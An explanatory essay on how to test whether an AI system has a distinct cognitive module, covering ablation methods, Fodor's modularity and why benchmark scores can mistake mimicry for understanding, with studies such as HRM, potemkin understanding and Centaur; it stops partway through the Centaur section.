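# How to tell whether an AI system has a distinct cognitive module, and when test scores mistake mimicry for understanding

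## What it means to say an AI system has a module for something

In cognitive science, a module is a distinct, specialized part of a mind, such as a system that handles faces or grammar and little else. Researchers and developers now apply the word to artificial intelligence, along with related terms such as "language network" and "social expert". The distinction matters in practice because if an ability has its own part, engineers could inspect, repair or remove that ability separately. Whether a given system has such a part is an empirical question that good performance alone does not answer.

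A claim from 2025 shows what is at stake. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, presented a small neural network for solving puzzles, known as HRM, and described one half of it as "a high-level module responsible for slow, abstract planning". The other half, the low-level module, handles fast and detailed computation. Each half keeps an internal state. The low-level module updates its state several times, the high-level module then updates once, and the cycle repeats. To say that this system has a planning module is to make up to four claims:

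1. *Performance.* The system does the task: it solves puzzles that call for planning.
2. *Engagement.* The task engages some part of the system.
3. *Selective need.* The system needs that part for this task and not for others.
4. *Role.* The part does what its name says. It plans, rather than, say, storing a draft of the answer.

A part can easily meet some of these conditions and not others. A car's brake lights come on whenever the driver brakes, but the car stops just as well without them, so they are engaged in braking but not needed for it. The battery is needed to start the car, but also to run the radio, so the need is not selective. A network might need a part for Sudoku and nothing else, but if that part only recognizes the layout of the grid, it would be wrong to call it a module for solving Sudoku.

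When people label a module, they tend to assume the claim about its role without arguing for it. The computer scientist Drew McDermott complained in 1976 that programmers who called a piece of code "UNDERSTAND" were begging the question. He suggested, in a passage that *wishful mnemonics* (2023) reproduces, calling the code "G0034" and seeing whether the programmer could still convince anyone of what it did. Samuels (2026), in *Modularity*, traces a similar complaint through the much older psychology of mental faculties, which could end up explaining a capacity to reason by a faculty of reason. If HRM's high-level module were called "part B", someone would have to argue that it plans.

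### Inside a neural network

A neural network is a long calculation that contains adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights until the network's outputs fit the training examples, and the weights normally stay fixed after that. Activity is the numbers the network computes from a particular input on the way to its output, so it varies from one input to the next. A layer is one stage of the calculation, and a unit is a single artificial neuron or, more loosely, one coordinate of a layer's activity.

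Most of the systems at issue are transformers, the design behind today's language models. (HRM's two modules are small transformers too.) A transformer takes its input as tokens, which in a text are words or pieces of words and in a Sudoku are the cells of the grid. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Every layer then does two jobs. An attention step lets each position take in information from other positions, and a feed-forward step transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither step replaces the old vector. Each computes an update and adds it, so that in outline

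$$x_{l+1} = x_l + \text{update}_l(x_l),$$

where $x_l$ is the activity that enters layer $l$. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. A late layer therefore works on the accumulated contributions of all the earlier ones, with no walls between them. In a language model, the final vector gives a probability for each possible next token.

### Three kinds of evidence

Behavioural evidence comes from the system's outputs alone, including test scores. Structural evidence is how the system is built, such as whether it has separate weights or labelled components, and whether two tasks share neurons. Functional evidence is what the parts do while the system works, including which parts a task engages and what changes when someone alters a part. If an experimenter damages a part and then tests the system, the score is functional evidence because it is used to measure the difference that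 the part makes.

| Claim | Behavioural | Structural | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Direct evidence, over the range tested | None | None without outputs to compare |
| Engagement | None | Shows which parts exist to be engaged | Recordings of activity during the task |
| Selective need | None from the intact system | Separate weights make it possible | Damage to the part, with tests on this task and others |
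| Role | Shows what there is to explain | None from a label | Specific changes to the part, with effects that the name predicts |

"Functional" has other senses in the literature, which causes confusion. Samuels explains that evolutionary psychologists take a mental system's function to be the effect for which natural selection favoured it. Software engineers run "functional tests" that check only outputs, so these tests are behavioural. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) require more than engagement. They use "functional modularity" only where there is a double dissociation, meaning that damage to each of two parts impairs that part's own task but not the other's.

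For HRM, all three kinds of evidence exist. The behavioural evidence is good but patchy. Wang and colleagues reported 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of grid puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* gives 32% on a hidden set of tasks, which is still impressive for a network with 27 million weights. HRM also solved 55% of very hard Sudokus. But Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, found that it could fail on a grid with a single empty cell, and that on very easy puzzles it kept a correct solution only about 75% of the time. Adding easier puzzles to the training data fixed this. So "HRM solves Sudoku" is true of the original model only for a range of puzzles that excludes some of the easiest.

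The structural evidence that HRM has a planning module is a box in its diagram. HRM does have two sets of weights, one of which updates less often. But Wang and colleagues gave both modules the same architecture and dimensions, so nothing in the design except the update schedule and the wiring makes one of them a planner, and its name reflects the role the designers hoped it would play.

This caution applies beyond HRM. *A Review of Modularization Techniques in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) defines modularity by connections alone: a network is modular if it splits into subnetworks with dense links inside and sparse links between. This definition doesn't specify what the subnetworks do. The experiments in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021) showed that a network can have moderately high structural separation and almost no division of labour.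 Only extreme separation guaranteed specialization. Modules built into a network can also go unused without any change to its architecture diagram. *Routing Networks and the Challenges of Modular and Compositional Computation* (Rosenbaum, Cases and colleagues, 2019) describes "module collapse", in which the component that assigns inputs to modules comes to use only one or two of them.

As functional evidence, Wang and colleagues offered a measurement of activity, the participation ratio:

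$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Each $\lambda_i$ is the amount of variation in a module's activity along one direction. The ratio is $n$ if the activity varies equally along $n$ directions and not at all along others. Across 100 Sudokus, the ratio was 89.95 for the high-level module and 30.22 for the low-level module. In an untrained copy, the ratios were 40.75 and 42.09. Training therefore made the modules different, which the diagram could not show. These results don't show that one module plans and the other executes, and Wang and colleagues call the evidence correlational.

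*Less is More* (2025) offers a simpler interpretation of the high-level module, whose state "is simply the current (embedded) solution", meaning the network's latest draft of the answer in numerical form. The low-level state holds working material. Draft answers to 100 different puzzles might well vary along many directions too, so the participation ratio cannot show whether the high-level module is planning or only storing the current draft.

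Two groups tested instead whether the two-part design accounts for the scores. Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, trained a version with no high-level module and a low-level module of twice the depth. It matched or slightly beat the original on Sudoku in less than half the running time. ARC Prize trained an ordinary transformer of the same size with the HRM procedure and, without tuning, came within about 5 percentage points of HRM on ARC-AGI-1. The outer loop, which feeds the network's result back in for another round, made a much larger difference, with one round of refinement adding 13 points. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) lists further analyses with similar findings.

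These results undercut the idea that HRM's scores come from a hierarchy of planner and worker. They don't show what the high-level module does in the original trained HRM, because in both cases the experimenters trained a new network, and a network trained without a high-level module can learn to do the task without one. Finding out what the module does in the original HRM requires intervening on that network.

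### Switching a part off

The standard way to interfere is ablation, which means switching off or replacing the activity of chosen parts to see what the system can no longer do. Machine-learning papers also use the word for training a second version from scratch without some component, as ARC Prize did in its "ablations". From here on, ablation means changing a trained network without retraining it.

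It comes in three usual forms, which differ in what the experimenter puts in place of the original activity.

Zero ablation, which sets a unit's activity to 0, is simple but can be badly misleading. For example, a unit's activity might lie between 3.9 and 4.1 on every input. The unit carries almost no information about the input, but the later layers learned their weights with a value of about 4 always present. Setting it to 0 gives those layers a value they never received in training, which may severely disrupt the output. The experimenter would then conclude that the unit is important, even though the network lost only a near-constant value.

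Mean ablation sets the activity to its average over many inputs. The unit in the example would stay near 4 and the output would hardly change, which is the correct result. But the average can also be a value that never occurs, as when a unit is always at either −1 or 1 and its mean is 0.

Replacement ablation swaps a part's activity for the activity the same part had on another input. The network really produces every copied value, although the combination with the rest of the activity may still be unusual. A well-chosen second input also makes the test more precise. Suppose a language model is continuing "The key to the cabinets" and the experimenter copies in one part's activity from "The keys to the cabinets". If the model's preferred next word changes from "is" to "are", that part carried information about whether the subject was singular or plural. If the second sentence had also been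 about a different topic, the change would be much harder to interpret.

Whatever form an ablation takes, the experimenter has to consider where the ablated part sits in the system. HRM, for example, reads its final answer from the state of its high-level module. Wiping that state at the last step would ruin the answer to a maze, a Sudoku or any other task, so the failure would not be evidence that the module is for planning. An ablation can show that a part is selectively needed for some tasks only if other tasks could have survived it.

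### Fodor's modules and functional specialization

The best-known account of modules is the philosopher Jerry Fodor's *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). Fodor listed nine typical features, but a system needs only most of them, to an interesting extent, to count as modular, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009). Four of these features matter most here. A Fodorian module is domain-specific, meaning it takes only a narrow range of inputs. It is fast, which for Fodor meant about half a second or less. It is automatic, which is why a native English speaker cannot hear spoken English as mere noise. It is also encapsulated, meaning it cannot draw on information held elsewhere in the mind while it works.

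Encapsulation is the central feature, and the Müller-Lyer illusion is the classic example. Two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. They still look unequal after the viewer has measured them, because the visual system cannot use the viewer's knowledge that they are equal.

By this standard, a planning module is close to a contradiction. Fodor argued that the systems behind belief and decision are not modular, since almost anything a person knows may be relevant to what they should believe. Later writers who wanted modules for reasoning and planning had to use a looser definition. Peter Carruthers gave up encapsulation in Fodor's sense. *Modularity in Cognition* (Barrett and Kurzban, 2006) argues that the central idea had always been functional specialization, and that critics who relied on Fodor's list missed it.

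Most AI studies use the looser notion, and some of Fodor's marks would be of little use to them anyway. Every layer of an ordinary transformer runs on every input, so "fast" and "automatic" do not distinguish one part from another. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) calls a system functionally specialized to some degree if a particular function consistently recruits only a sub-component of it, and modular if the specialization is very pronounced. This report uses a similar definition but adds a test. A module is a part of a system that does one kind of work and that someone can change or remove largely without affecting the rest. Modularity in this sense is a matter of degree and does not require encapsulation.

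A part can be specialized without being encapsulated, because specialization is about what work the part does and encapsulation is about what information it can use. A tax accountant with access to every file in the company still only does taxes. This is normal in a transformer. A group of units might matter only for grammar and still compute its contribution from the residual stream, which every earlier layer has added to. HRM's modules are not encapsulated either, since each takes the other's state as an input.

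The part can also be a combination of units' activities rather than a set of units. If one task depends on the sum of two units' activities and another on the difference, removing either unit harms both tasks, so a search unit by unit would find no module. But an experimenter could cancel the sum without changing the difference, which would harm only the first task. Saha and colleagues trained small networks on 11 simple cognitive tasks and looked for such separations by zeroing linear combinations of units as well as single units. In one type of network, the score for selective damage to two unrelated tasks was 0.00 when they zeroed whole units and 0.47 when they zeroed the best linear combinations.

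## What a test score can and cannot show

HRM's puzzle scores left open whether it had a planning module, and higher scores on broader tests leave the same question open. Most of these tests are benchmarks, fixed sets of questions with a standard way of marking the answers. When a language model does well on a reasoning benchmark and someone concludes that it has a reasoning module, the argument runs roughly like this:

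1. The system scored well on a test that carries the name of an ability.
2. It would do about as well on other questions of the same kind.
3. Doing well on such questions takes that ability.
4. A system with that ability has a distinct part that does the work.
5. So the system has a module for the ability.

Critics of benchmarks mostly attack premises 2 and 3. But premise 4 needs separate support, which even a perfect test of reasoning would not provide.

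### Other questions of the same kind

MMLU, a popular test of knowledge in 57 subjects, has about 16,000 multiple-choice questions. With four options each, the answer key would fit in about 4 kilobytes, which is tiny next to a language model with billions of weights. Such tests are public, and developers train models on text from the web, so a model may have seen the questions and answers. The journalist Ananya notes in *AI’s understanding and reasoning skills can’t be assessed by current tests* that OpenAI acknowledged that parts of two benchmarks were in GPT-4's training data. A model that had only memorized the answers would do well on the test but badly on other questions.

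New questions can help show whether a model has memorized the answers to a public test. In *Line Goes Up?*, James Fodor (2025; not Jerry Fodor, who wrote *The Modularity of Mind*) cites a science benchmark on which GPT-4 got 65% of the fixed, public physics questions right but only 26% of newly generated ones. Some of that gap may exist because the new questions were harder, and GPT-4 is now an old model, but memorization can inflate scores on any public test, however capable the model. New questions also need to differ in more than their numbers, because a model can learn the form of a question as well as its answer.

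### Right answers without the ability

Even if the score carries over to new questions, the system may be answering them without the ability the test is meant to measure. In the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common sense, the system must identify what a pronoun refers to. In one example, a tree has crashed through the roof of a house, and the owner needs to get "it" removed in one version and repaired in the other. People work out the answer from what they know about trees and roofs, but a language model could pick the roof for "repaired" just because those words often occur together. Ananya reports that in 2021 Yanai Elazar and colleagues gave the language model RoBERTa nonsensical versions of the sentences, which people would not be expected to answer correctly. RoBERTa still got at least 60% right, when guessing would give 50%. It had scored over 80% on the real test in some cases,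 so word associations probably explain some of that score, though not necessarily all of it.

The philosopher Ned Block described an extreme case of this in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagined a machine that takes an hour-long typed conversation test. People can type only finitely many things in an hour, so in principle a very large team of programmers could list every possible conversation in which one party's replies are all sensible. The machine stores this list. Each time the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with everything typed so far, picks one at random and types its next sentence. It would reply sensibly to anything the judge could type, but according to Block it "has the intelligence of a toaster", and all the intelligence in its replies is that of the programmers.

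The machine shows that outputs alone don't determine the inner process. This is true even if we count the answers the system would give to questions nobody asks, so in principle, adding more questions of the same kind would not help. Block claimed only that some processes don't qualify as intelligent, whatever they output. He thought that Martians who behaved like us but processed information very differently would obviously be intelligent.

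A published reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, disputes the example, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not the nature of its processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. This dispute matters less for the question of modules, because a system that searches a list and a system that works out its replies have different parts, whether or not the machine's behaviour would show that it is unintelligent.

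The example doesn't show that success in a real test means nothing, because nobody could build the machine. Block considers an estimate that English has about $10^{30}$ grammatical sentences of 20 words, and supposes that $10^{15}$ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation has 100 sentences, the number of possible conversations is

$$(10^{15})^{100} = 10^{1500},$$

which is far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replied that he needed only a logical possibility, since his target was a definition of intelligence. He also thought that a smaller version might be feasible. It could use an 850-word vocabulary, avoid storing the same openings repeatedly, and fall back on stock tricks when stuck, as distracted people do. But he conceded that such savings only postpone the explosion.

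What a score shows depends partly on how many questions the tester could have asked. The answers to MMLU take up 4 kilobytes, but a table covering every possible hour-long conversation would not fit in the universe. A system that does well in long, open-ended conversations is therefore not using a complete table, and its success is evidence about what is inside it. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the same success would be without the ability being tested, which a later section treats in Bayesian terms. But the system could still be using many other processes, including the kind of word association that helped RoBERTa.

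### Why exams work better for people

Twenty questions can show whether a child can add fractions, because children who can't tend to fail in a few familiar ways. Many of them add the tops and then the bottoms, so that 1/2 + 1/3 becomes 2/5, and a short exam can easily catch that mistake. A trained network might learn to add fractions only when the denominators are below 20. Children don't learn that way, so teachers don't check for it, and the exam would miss it.

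HRM's failures on easy Sudokus were of this kind. A grid with a single empty cell would be pointless in an exam for human experts, since anyone who can solve very hard Sudokus can fill it in, but it was informative as a test of HRM.

There is also some evidence that the questions that are hard for people are not the ones that are hard for models. GPQA is a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Human experts did four times as well as non-experts on the hardest questions and twice as well on the easier ones. James Fodor points out that the language models in the original study scored about the same on both. He suspects that they may have been relying on superficial rules of thumb, though a system with a sound but unusual grasp of chemistry could also produce this pattern.

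With people, examiners also have a lot of other evidence. When someone tells us they are in pain, for example, we know that they have a nervous system like ours, learned as a child what pain is, and share our evolutionary history (Konigsberg, 2026, *Beyond Behavior*). These facts support the inference from what they say to what is going on inside them. With a machine, that inference rests on behaviour alone. Researchers still often test models on material written for people, a habit that Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, count among five human-centred assumptions that shape research on language models. The next section describes experiments, on "Potemkin" understanding and on a model called Centaur, that test for failures people would not be expected to make.

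### Checking what a benchmark measures

Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for things they cannot measure directly, such as personality traits. Researchers can check it by comparing models' scores across many tests. Scores on two mathematics tests should correlate with each other (convergent validity), and more strongly than either does with scores on a test of something else (discriminant validity). If mathematics scores correlate just as strongly with geography scores, researchers have found a general tendency to score well and have no evidence for a separate mathematical ability.

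Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, put numbers on this for language models. The simplest statistical model of the problem is

$$x = Lf + e.$$

Here $x$ is a list of one model's scores on many tests, $f$ is a list of the model's levels on a smaller number of underlying factors, $L$ records how strongly each test depends on each factor, and $e$ is error. If two tests measure mathematics, they should depend strongly on the same factor, and a geography test should depend on it less.

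Kearns's analysis of public leaderboard results suggests that 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of varied reasoning problems, mostly measure the same thing. The average correlation between subtasks was 0.64, where 1 would mean that two subtasks rank the models identically. Correlations ranged from 0.11 for two dissimilar subtasks to 0.93 for two that both involve looking up attributes in a list. Larger models tend to do better on most things, and when Kearns removed the part of each score that model size predicted, the average fell to 0.48. A standard factor analysis attributed 72% of the variation that the subtasks share to one factor, which was the strongest influence on 15 of the 19.

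Kearns proposed a better analysis, which includes model size and assumes an S-shaped relationship between ability and score. It split up the large factor, so that the three biggest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. Kearns credits the improvement to separating size from ability, but his own results suggest that the split came mostly from the S-shaped curve, because a version with the curve but without size gave 41%, 37% and 14%. The new factors also still correlated with size. When he used them to predict scores on a subtask he had held back, the average error was 1.16, against 1.47 for an existing method, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). The scores probably reflect more than one ability, but the apparent number depends heavily on the analyst's assumptions.

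### From an ability to a part

Even a clear mathematics factor would only describe how models differ from one another. It would not show that any model has a mathematics module inside it. Athletes' sprinting results, for example, may well correlate with their long-jump results, but no athlete has a separate organ for sprinting and jumping. The analysis can also miss a module that does exist. If every model had an equally good module for addition, their addition scores would hardly differ and the analysis would find no addition factor.

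A simpler problem is that a single score adds different things together. Suppose a test has 50 questions on arithmetic and 50 on reading. One system gets 45 and 25 right, another gets 35 and 35, and both score 70. Reporting the two halves separately would reveal this difference. But even two systems that gave the same answer to every question could have different parts. A firm's payroll and invoices look the same whether one clerk does both jobs or two clerks do one each, until a clerk is ill and either both jobs stop or only one does. Neural networks can also reach equal scores while sending their inputs through different components, as a later section describes.

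Other behavioural evidence can reveal more about a process than a score does. Konigsberg describes a 1971 experiment in which the psychologists Shepard and Metzler showed people two drawings and asked whether they depicted the same object at different angles. People took about one second longer for every 60 degrees of rotation, which suggests that they were turning the object in their minds, something the number of correct answers would not have shown. But the response times don't show whether mental rotation uses a part of the brain dedicated to it. Finding that out would require looking at the brain or studying damage to it.

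### Breaking a benchmark into abilities

Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Profiling*, used damage to find out which abilities a benchmark draws on. They defined ten abilities, such as deductive reasoning, quantitative reasoning and recall of stored facts, and used a language model to write 2,000 multiple-choice questions for each. Their main subject was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. For each ability $a$, they first estimated how much every weight $\theta_j$ mattered:

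$$I_j^a \approx \left|\frac{\partial L_a}{\partial \theta_j}\,\theta_j\right|.$$

$L_a$ is the model's loss, a measure of how wrong it is, on the questions for that ability. The formula approximates how much the loss would change if the weight were zero. Kim and colleagues then set the top 1.024% of the feed-forward weights to zero and ran the damaged model on ten well-known benchmarks. They converted each drop in performance $P$ into an impact score:

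$$\text{impact} = \frac{P_{\text{intact}} - P_{\text{damaged}}}{P_{\text{intact}} - P_{\text{chance}}}.$$

For example, if accuracy on a four-option test fell from 85% to 79%, the impact would be 6/60, or 0.1. An impact of 1 would mean that the model was reduced to guessing.

The table gives the results for six benchmarks whose names or usual descriptions point to one of the ten abilities.

| Benchmark | Ability one would expect | Its impact | Ability with the largest impact |
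|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Quantitative reasoning | 0.060 | Recall of stored facts, 0.091 |
| LogiQA | Deductive reasoning | 0.019 | Commonsense and temporal reasoning, both 0.033 |
| BIG-Bench Logical Deduction | Deductive reasoning | 0.068 | Quantitative reasoning, 0.069 |
| HellaSwag (everyday events) | Commonsense reasoning | 0.034 | Inductive reasoning, 0.041 |
| CommonsenseQA | Commonsense reasoning | 0.026 | Inductive reasoning, 0.064 |
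| NQ-Open (factual questions) | Recall of stored facts | 0.086 | Spatial reasoning, 0.094 |

The expected ability did not have the largest impact in any of the six. On CommonsenseQA, the commonsense weights tied for the smallest impact. The impacts were also small. On eight of the ten benchmarks, all were below 0.1. The other two, both programming benchmarks, had larger impacts, up to 0.33.

Kim and colleagues conclude that most benchmarks draw on a mixture of abilities, which is very plausible. But another explanation for the table is that the weights they zeroed do not correspond to the abilities. All ten question sets had the same four-option format and came from the same language model. Weights that help with any question of that format could rank high for every ability, and zeroing them would do a little damage everywhere. The impact score compares the damaged model only with the intact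 one, so to tell the two explanations apart, one would also want to zero the same number of randomly chosen weights, and to check that removing the "deductive" weights harms deduction questions more than the other nine sets.

Some of the published numbers also conflict. Zeroing the weights for recalling details from a passage lowered accuracy on NQ-Open from 17.9% to 12.0%. By the formula, that is an impact of 0.33, but the paper's table lists 0.09. The general finding of mixed abilities may well hold after a correction, but the exact profiles are not reliable enough to show which ability a benchmark needs most.

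### When a low score misleads

A test score can understate a system's ability as well as overstate it. Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, the use of that capacity on a particular occasion. A child who has the capacity being tested may still fail because she doesn't understand how the question is worded. The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that comparisons between people and machines should respect this distinction, as van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) explain in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*.

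In the false-belief test, someone moves Maxi's chocolate from a blue cupboard to a green one while he is out, and the test-taker must say where he will look for it. If the test requires the answer "A" or "B", a model that has only learned to continue text may write another sentence of the story instead, and the scorer marks it wrong. But if the model gives "blue" a much higher probability than "green" as the next word after "Maxi looks in the cupboard that is", it may well have the capacity the test was meant to measure. Test conditions can also be unequal, since human participants often get instructions and practice trials while models get neither.

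*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes two ways that evaluators miss a capacity a model has. One is auxiliary oversight, which means overlooking a side issue, such as the answer format, that lowered the score. The other is mechanistic chauvinism, which means dismissing a success because the model did not achieve it in a human way. A related mistake is to hold models to a standard that people don't meet. In grammar, for example, a critic might expect near-perfect accuracy from a neural network but excuse human errors as slips (*Language Models as Models of Language*, 2024).

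A module can work properly while the system as a whole fails the test. A model could have a component that tracks grammar and still give ungrammatical answers because other components interfere with it. So neither a low score nor a high one is enough to tell whether a system has a module. Millière and Rathkopf think looking inside the model is the most direct way to find out whether something other than the tested ability is lowering its score. But they warn that researchers can decode a feature or circuit from a large network even when it contributes little to what the network does, so those who expect a human-like mechanism may find one that the model barely uses.

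## Experiments that tell mimicry from understanding

A pupil who has memorized the seven times table can say what 7 × 8 is but may not be able to say how many days are in eight weeks. Mimicry here means answering test-like questions correctly by a process that doesn't work on other tasks that need the ability being tested. Understanding means an ability that carries over to new forms, uses and consequences of the same concept. Some philosophers require more for understanding, such as conscious experience, which the experiments below don't test for.

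The question about weeks is an example of the usual experiment, in which researchers keep the concept the same, change something else, and check whether the model still succeeds. They have reworded questions, asked models to use concepts the models could define, removed information that a task depends on, and written instructions that go against familiar patterns of text. All of this evidence is behavioural, so it can't reveal a module, but it can rule out some explanations of a high score.

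### Rewording the question

In 2024, researchers at Apple built a test called GSM-Symbolic by turning school mathematics questions into templates and filling in new names and numbers. The models of the time scored lower when only the numbers changed, and adding one irrelevant clause lowered scores by as much as 65%. Much stronger models have since replaced those models, but the method is still in use.

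Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, applied a similar method to the knowledge test MMLU. They had GPT-4o paraphrase 100 questions and also write an indirect version of each, replacing the names of key people or things with descriptions. For example, "Napoleon" might become "the French emperor who was exiled to Saint Helena". Six models averaged 61.5% on the original questions, 56.4% on the paraphrases and 54.5% on the indirect versions.

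Those drops are modest, and their cause is unclear. An indirect question can require an extra fact. If a question identifies Napoleon by his place of exile, someone who knows his battles but not where he was exiled might get it wrong. Rewording can also make a question easier. GPT-4o scored 58.8% on the originals and 67.7% on its own paraphrases, the opposite of what we would expect if it had memorized the originals.

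The numbers have problems too. Broken down by subject, the same results average 66.0% on the originals, which would make the drop to the indirect versions 11.5 points instead of 7.0. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, reportedly got only 29.2% of the originals right, when guessing would give 25%. A fault in collecting or marking its answers seems a more likely cause than a lack of knowledge.

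Experimenters can check whether a changed task is harder than the original by giving both versions to people, or they can choose changes that make the task easier. HRM's failure on Sudokus with a single empty cell is convincing because these puzzles are easier than ordinary Sudokus.

Reddy M and Karmakar also looked for more direct signs that test questions had been in the training data, which is called contamination. A web search found close matches, with the answer, for 13.8% of 513 MMLU questions. They estimated that contamination raised accuracy by about 4 percentage points. But they got this figure by multiplying accuracy by the contamination rate and by 0.4, without comparing models' accuracy on the matched and unmatched questions, so it is more an assumption than a measurement.

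They then hid parts of the questions and asked the models to fill them in. This flagged 72.5% of questions as memorized, but much of that figure comes from models supplying a missing word, which they can often guess from context, as in "The ambulance took the patient to the ___". The models also reproduced a hidden wrong answer word for word 14.2% of the time. This is stronger evidence of memorization, although some wrong answers can be guessed too. If the visible options are 2, 4 and 6, the hidden one may well be 8. The models had probably seen some of the questions, but the experiments don't establish how many.

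### Defining a concept and using it

People who can define a haiku can normally recognize one. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this also holds for language models. The name comes from Potemkin villages, façades built to look like real settlements.

The definition starts with the set $X$ of all strings relevant to a concept, such as all possible poems. An interpretation of the concept is a function $f$ that labels each string 1 if it counts as a valid use of the concept and 0 if not. The correct interpretation is $f^*$, and $F_h$ is the set of interpretations that people might hold, including mistaken ones such as the belief that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables. $F_h$ excludes interpretations that nobody holds, such as the belief that the lines have 5, 7 and 5 syllables except in poems about frogs.

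A keystone is a minimal set of questions $S$ that only a person with the correct interpretation would get entirely right:

$$f \in F_h \text{ and } f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \;\Rightarrow\; f = f^*.$$

A model has potemkin understanding if it answers every question in $S$ correctly but $f \neq f^*$. Each string it gets wrong is a potemkin. A model with the frog exception would pass an exam designed for people.

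Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether models that can define a concept can also use it. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The models then had to classify examples of the concepts, generate new examples that met certain constraints, and edit examples so that they did or did not fit the concept. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then, when asked, said that the word didn't rhyme.

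The potemkin rate is the share of these tasks that a model got wrong after defining the concept correctly. For classification, the published rate is doubled so that guessing gives a rate of 1. The overall classification rate of 0.55 therefore means that models misclassified 27.5% of examples. They failed 40% of the generation tasks and 40% of the editing tasks.

The last column of the table below comes from a separate test of coherence. The experimenters asked a model to produce either an example or a non-example of a concept. In a new conversation, they showed the model its own output and asked whether it was an example. The table gives raw error and disagreement rates, without the doubling.

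| Model | Classification errors | Generation errors | Editing errors | Disagreement with its own output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-3.5 | 24.5% | 23% | 29% | 30.5% |
| GPT-4o | 26.5% | 38% | 35% | 32% |
| Gemini-2.0 | 27% | 41% | 43% | 4.5% |
| Llama-3.3 | 28.5% | 43% | 36% | 9.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.5% | 38% | 36% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5% | 39% | 52% | 2% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% | 6.5% |

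Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that the models' grasp of concepts is incoherent as well as mistaken. That fits Claude-3.5 and GPT-4o, whose answers contradicted each other almost a third of the time. DeepSeek-R1 is a much weaker fit, because its answers were inconsistent only 2% of the time, yet it failed about half of the editing tasks. Either it had consistent misconceptions or something else about the tasks caused the failures. For example, a model asked for a game with a certain number of players might give a good example of the concept but with the wrong number of players.

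The most important gap is that the experimenters didn't give the tasks to people. A potemkin is by definition an error that a person who passed the keystone would not make, but the evidence that people wouldn't make these errors is a set of striking examples. The rhyme example is convincing, but others are less clear, such as judging whether a Reddit post shows a particular psychological bias. The experimenters used a majority vote of experts to decide whether the models' own examples of biases were correct, so they evidently expected even experts to disagree sometimes.

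People also fail altered questions. In the psychologist Peter Wason's selection task, most people can't work out which cards to turn over to check an abstract rule about letters and numbers, but they do much better when a rule of the same form is about the legal drinking age. A model's error rate of 27.5% would be strong evidence of a non-human misunderstanding if people who gave correct definitions erred 3% of the time, but very weak evidence if they erred 25% of the time.

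A second, automated procedure has a similar weakness. A model that had answered an MMLU question correctly wrote related questions, answered them, and graded its answers, including some it had deliberately made slightly wrong. The grade differed from the expected one in 31% of cases. In one example, Claude-3.5 was asked to write and answer a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers. It correctly called them third cousins, then rejected that answer when grading it. Mancoridis and colleagues treat the rate as a lower bound on potemkins. But the rate measures inconsistency, which people show too. A student who makes a slip and catches it on rereading would also add to it.

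All seven models in the table date from 2024 or early 2025, so the rates describe older models. The method would work just as well on current models, ideally with a human comparison group.

### Centaur, a model of human choices

Unlike the models in the experiments so far, which were scored on giving correct answers, Centaur is scored on matching what a particular person did, including the person's mistakes. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) presented Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of the mind. They built it by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model, which means they trained it further on a narrower dataset. This dataset, Psych-101, covered 160 psychology experiments, with about 60,000 participants and 10.7 million choices.

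Each training example was a transcript of one person's session, with the instructions, what the person saw, each choice and often its result. Training taught Centaur to predict only the choices. "We essentially taught it to mimic the choices", Binz told The New York Times (2025). Centaur was therefore meant to mimic people's choices in the everyday sense, but critics dispute whether it bases its predictions on the task, as people do when they choose, or on patterns in the transcripts that have little to do with the task.

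The standard measure of fit is the negative log-likelihood. If the model gave probability $p$ to the choice a person made, its loss on that choice is $-\ln p$, so lower is better. Guessing between two options gives a loss of 0.69. On people who were not in the training data, Centaur's average loss was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama without fine-tuning and 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments. This means that Centaur gave the person's actual choice a probability of about 64%, compared with about 56% for Llama and 57% for the psychologists' models.

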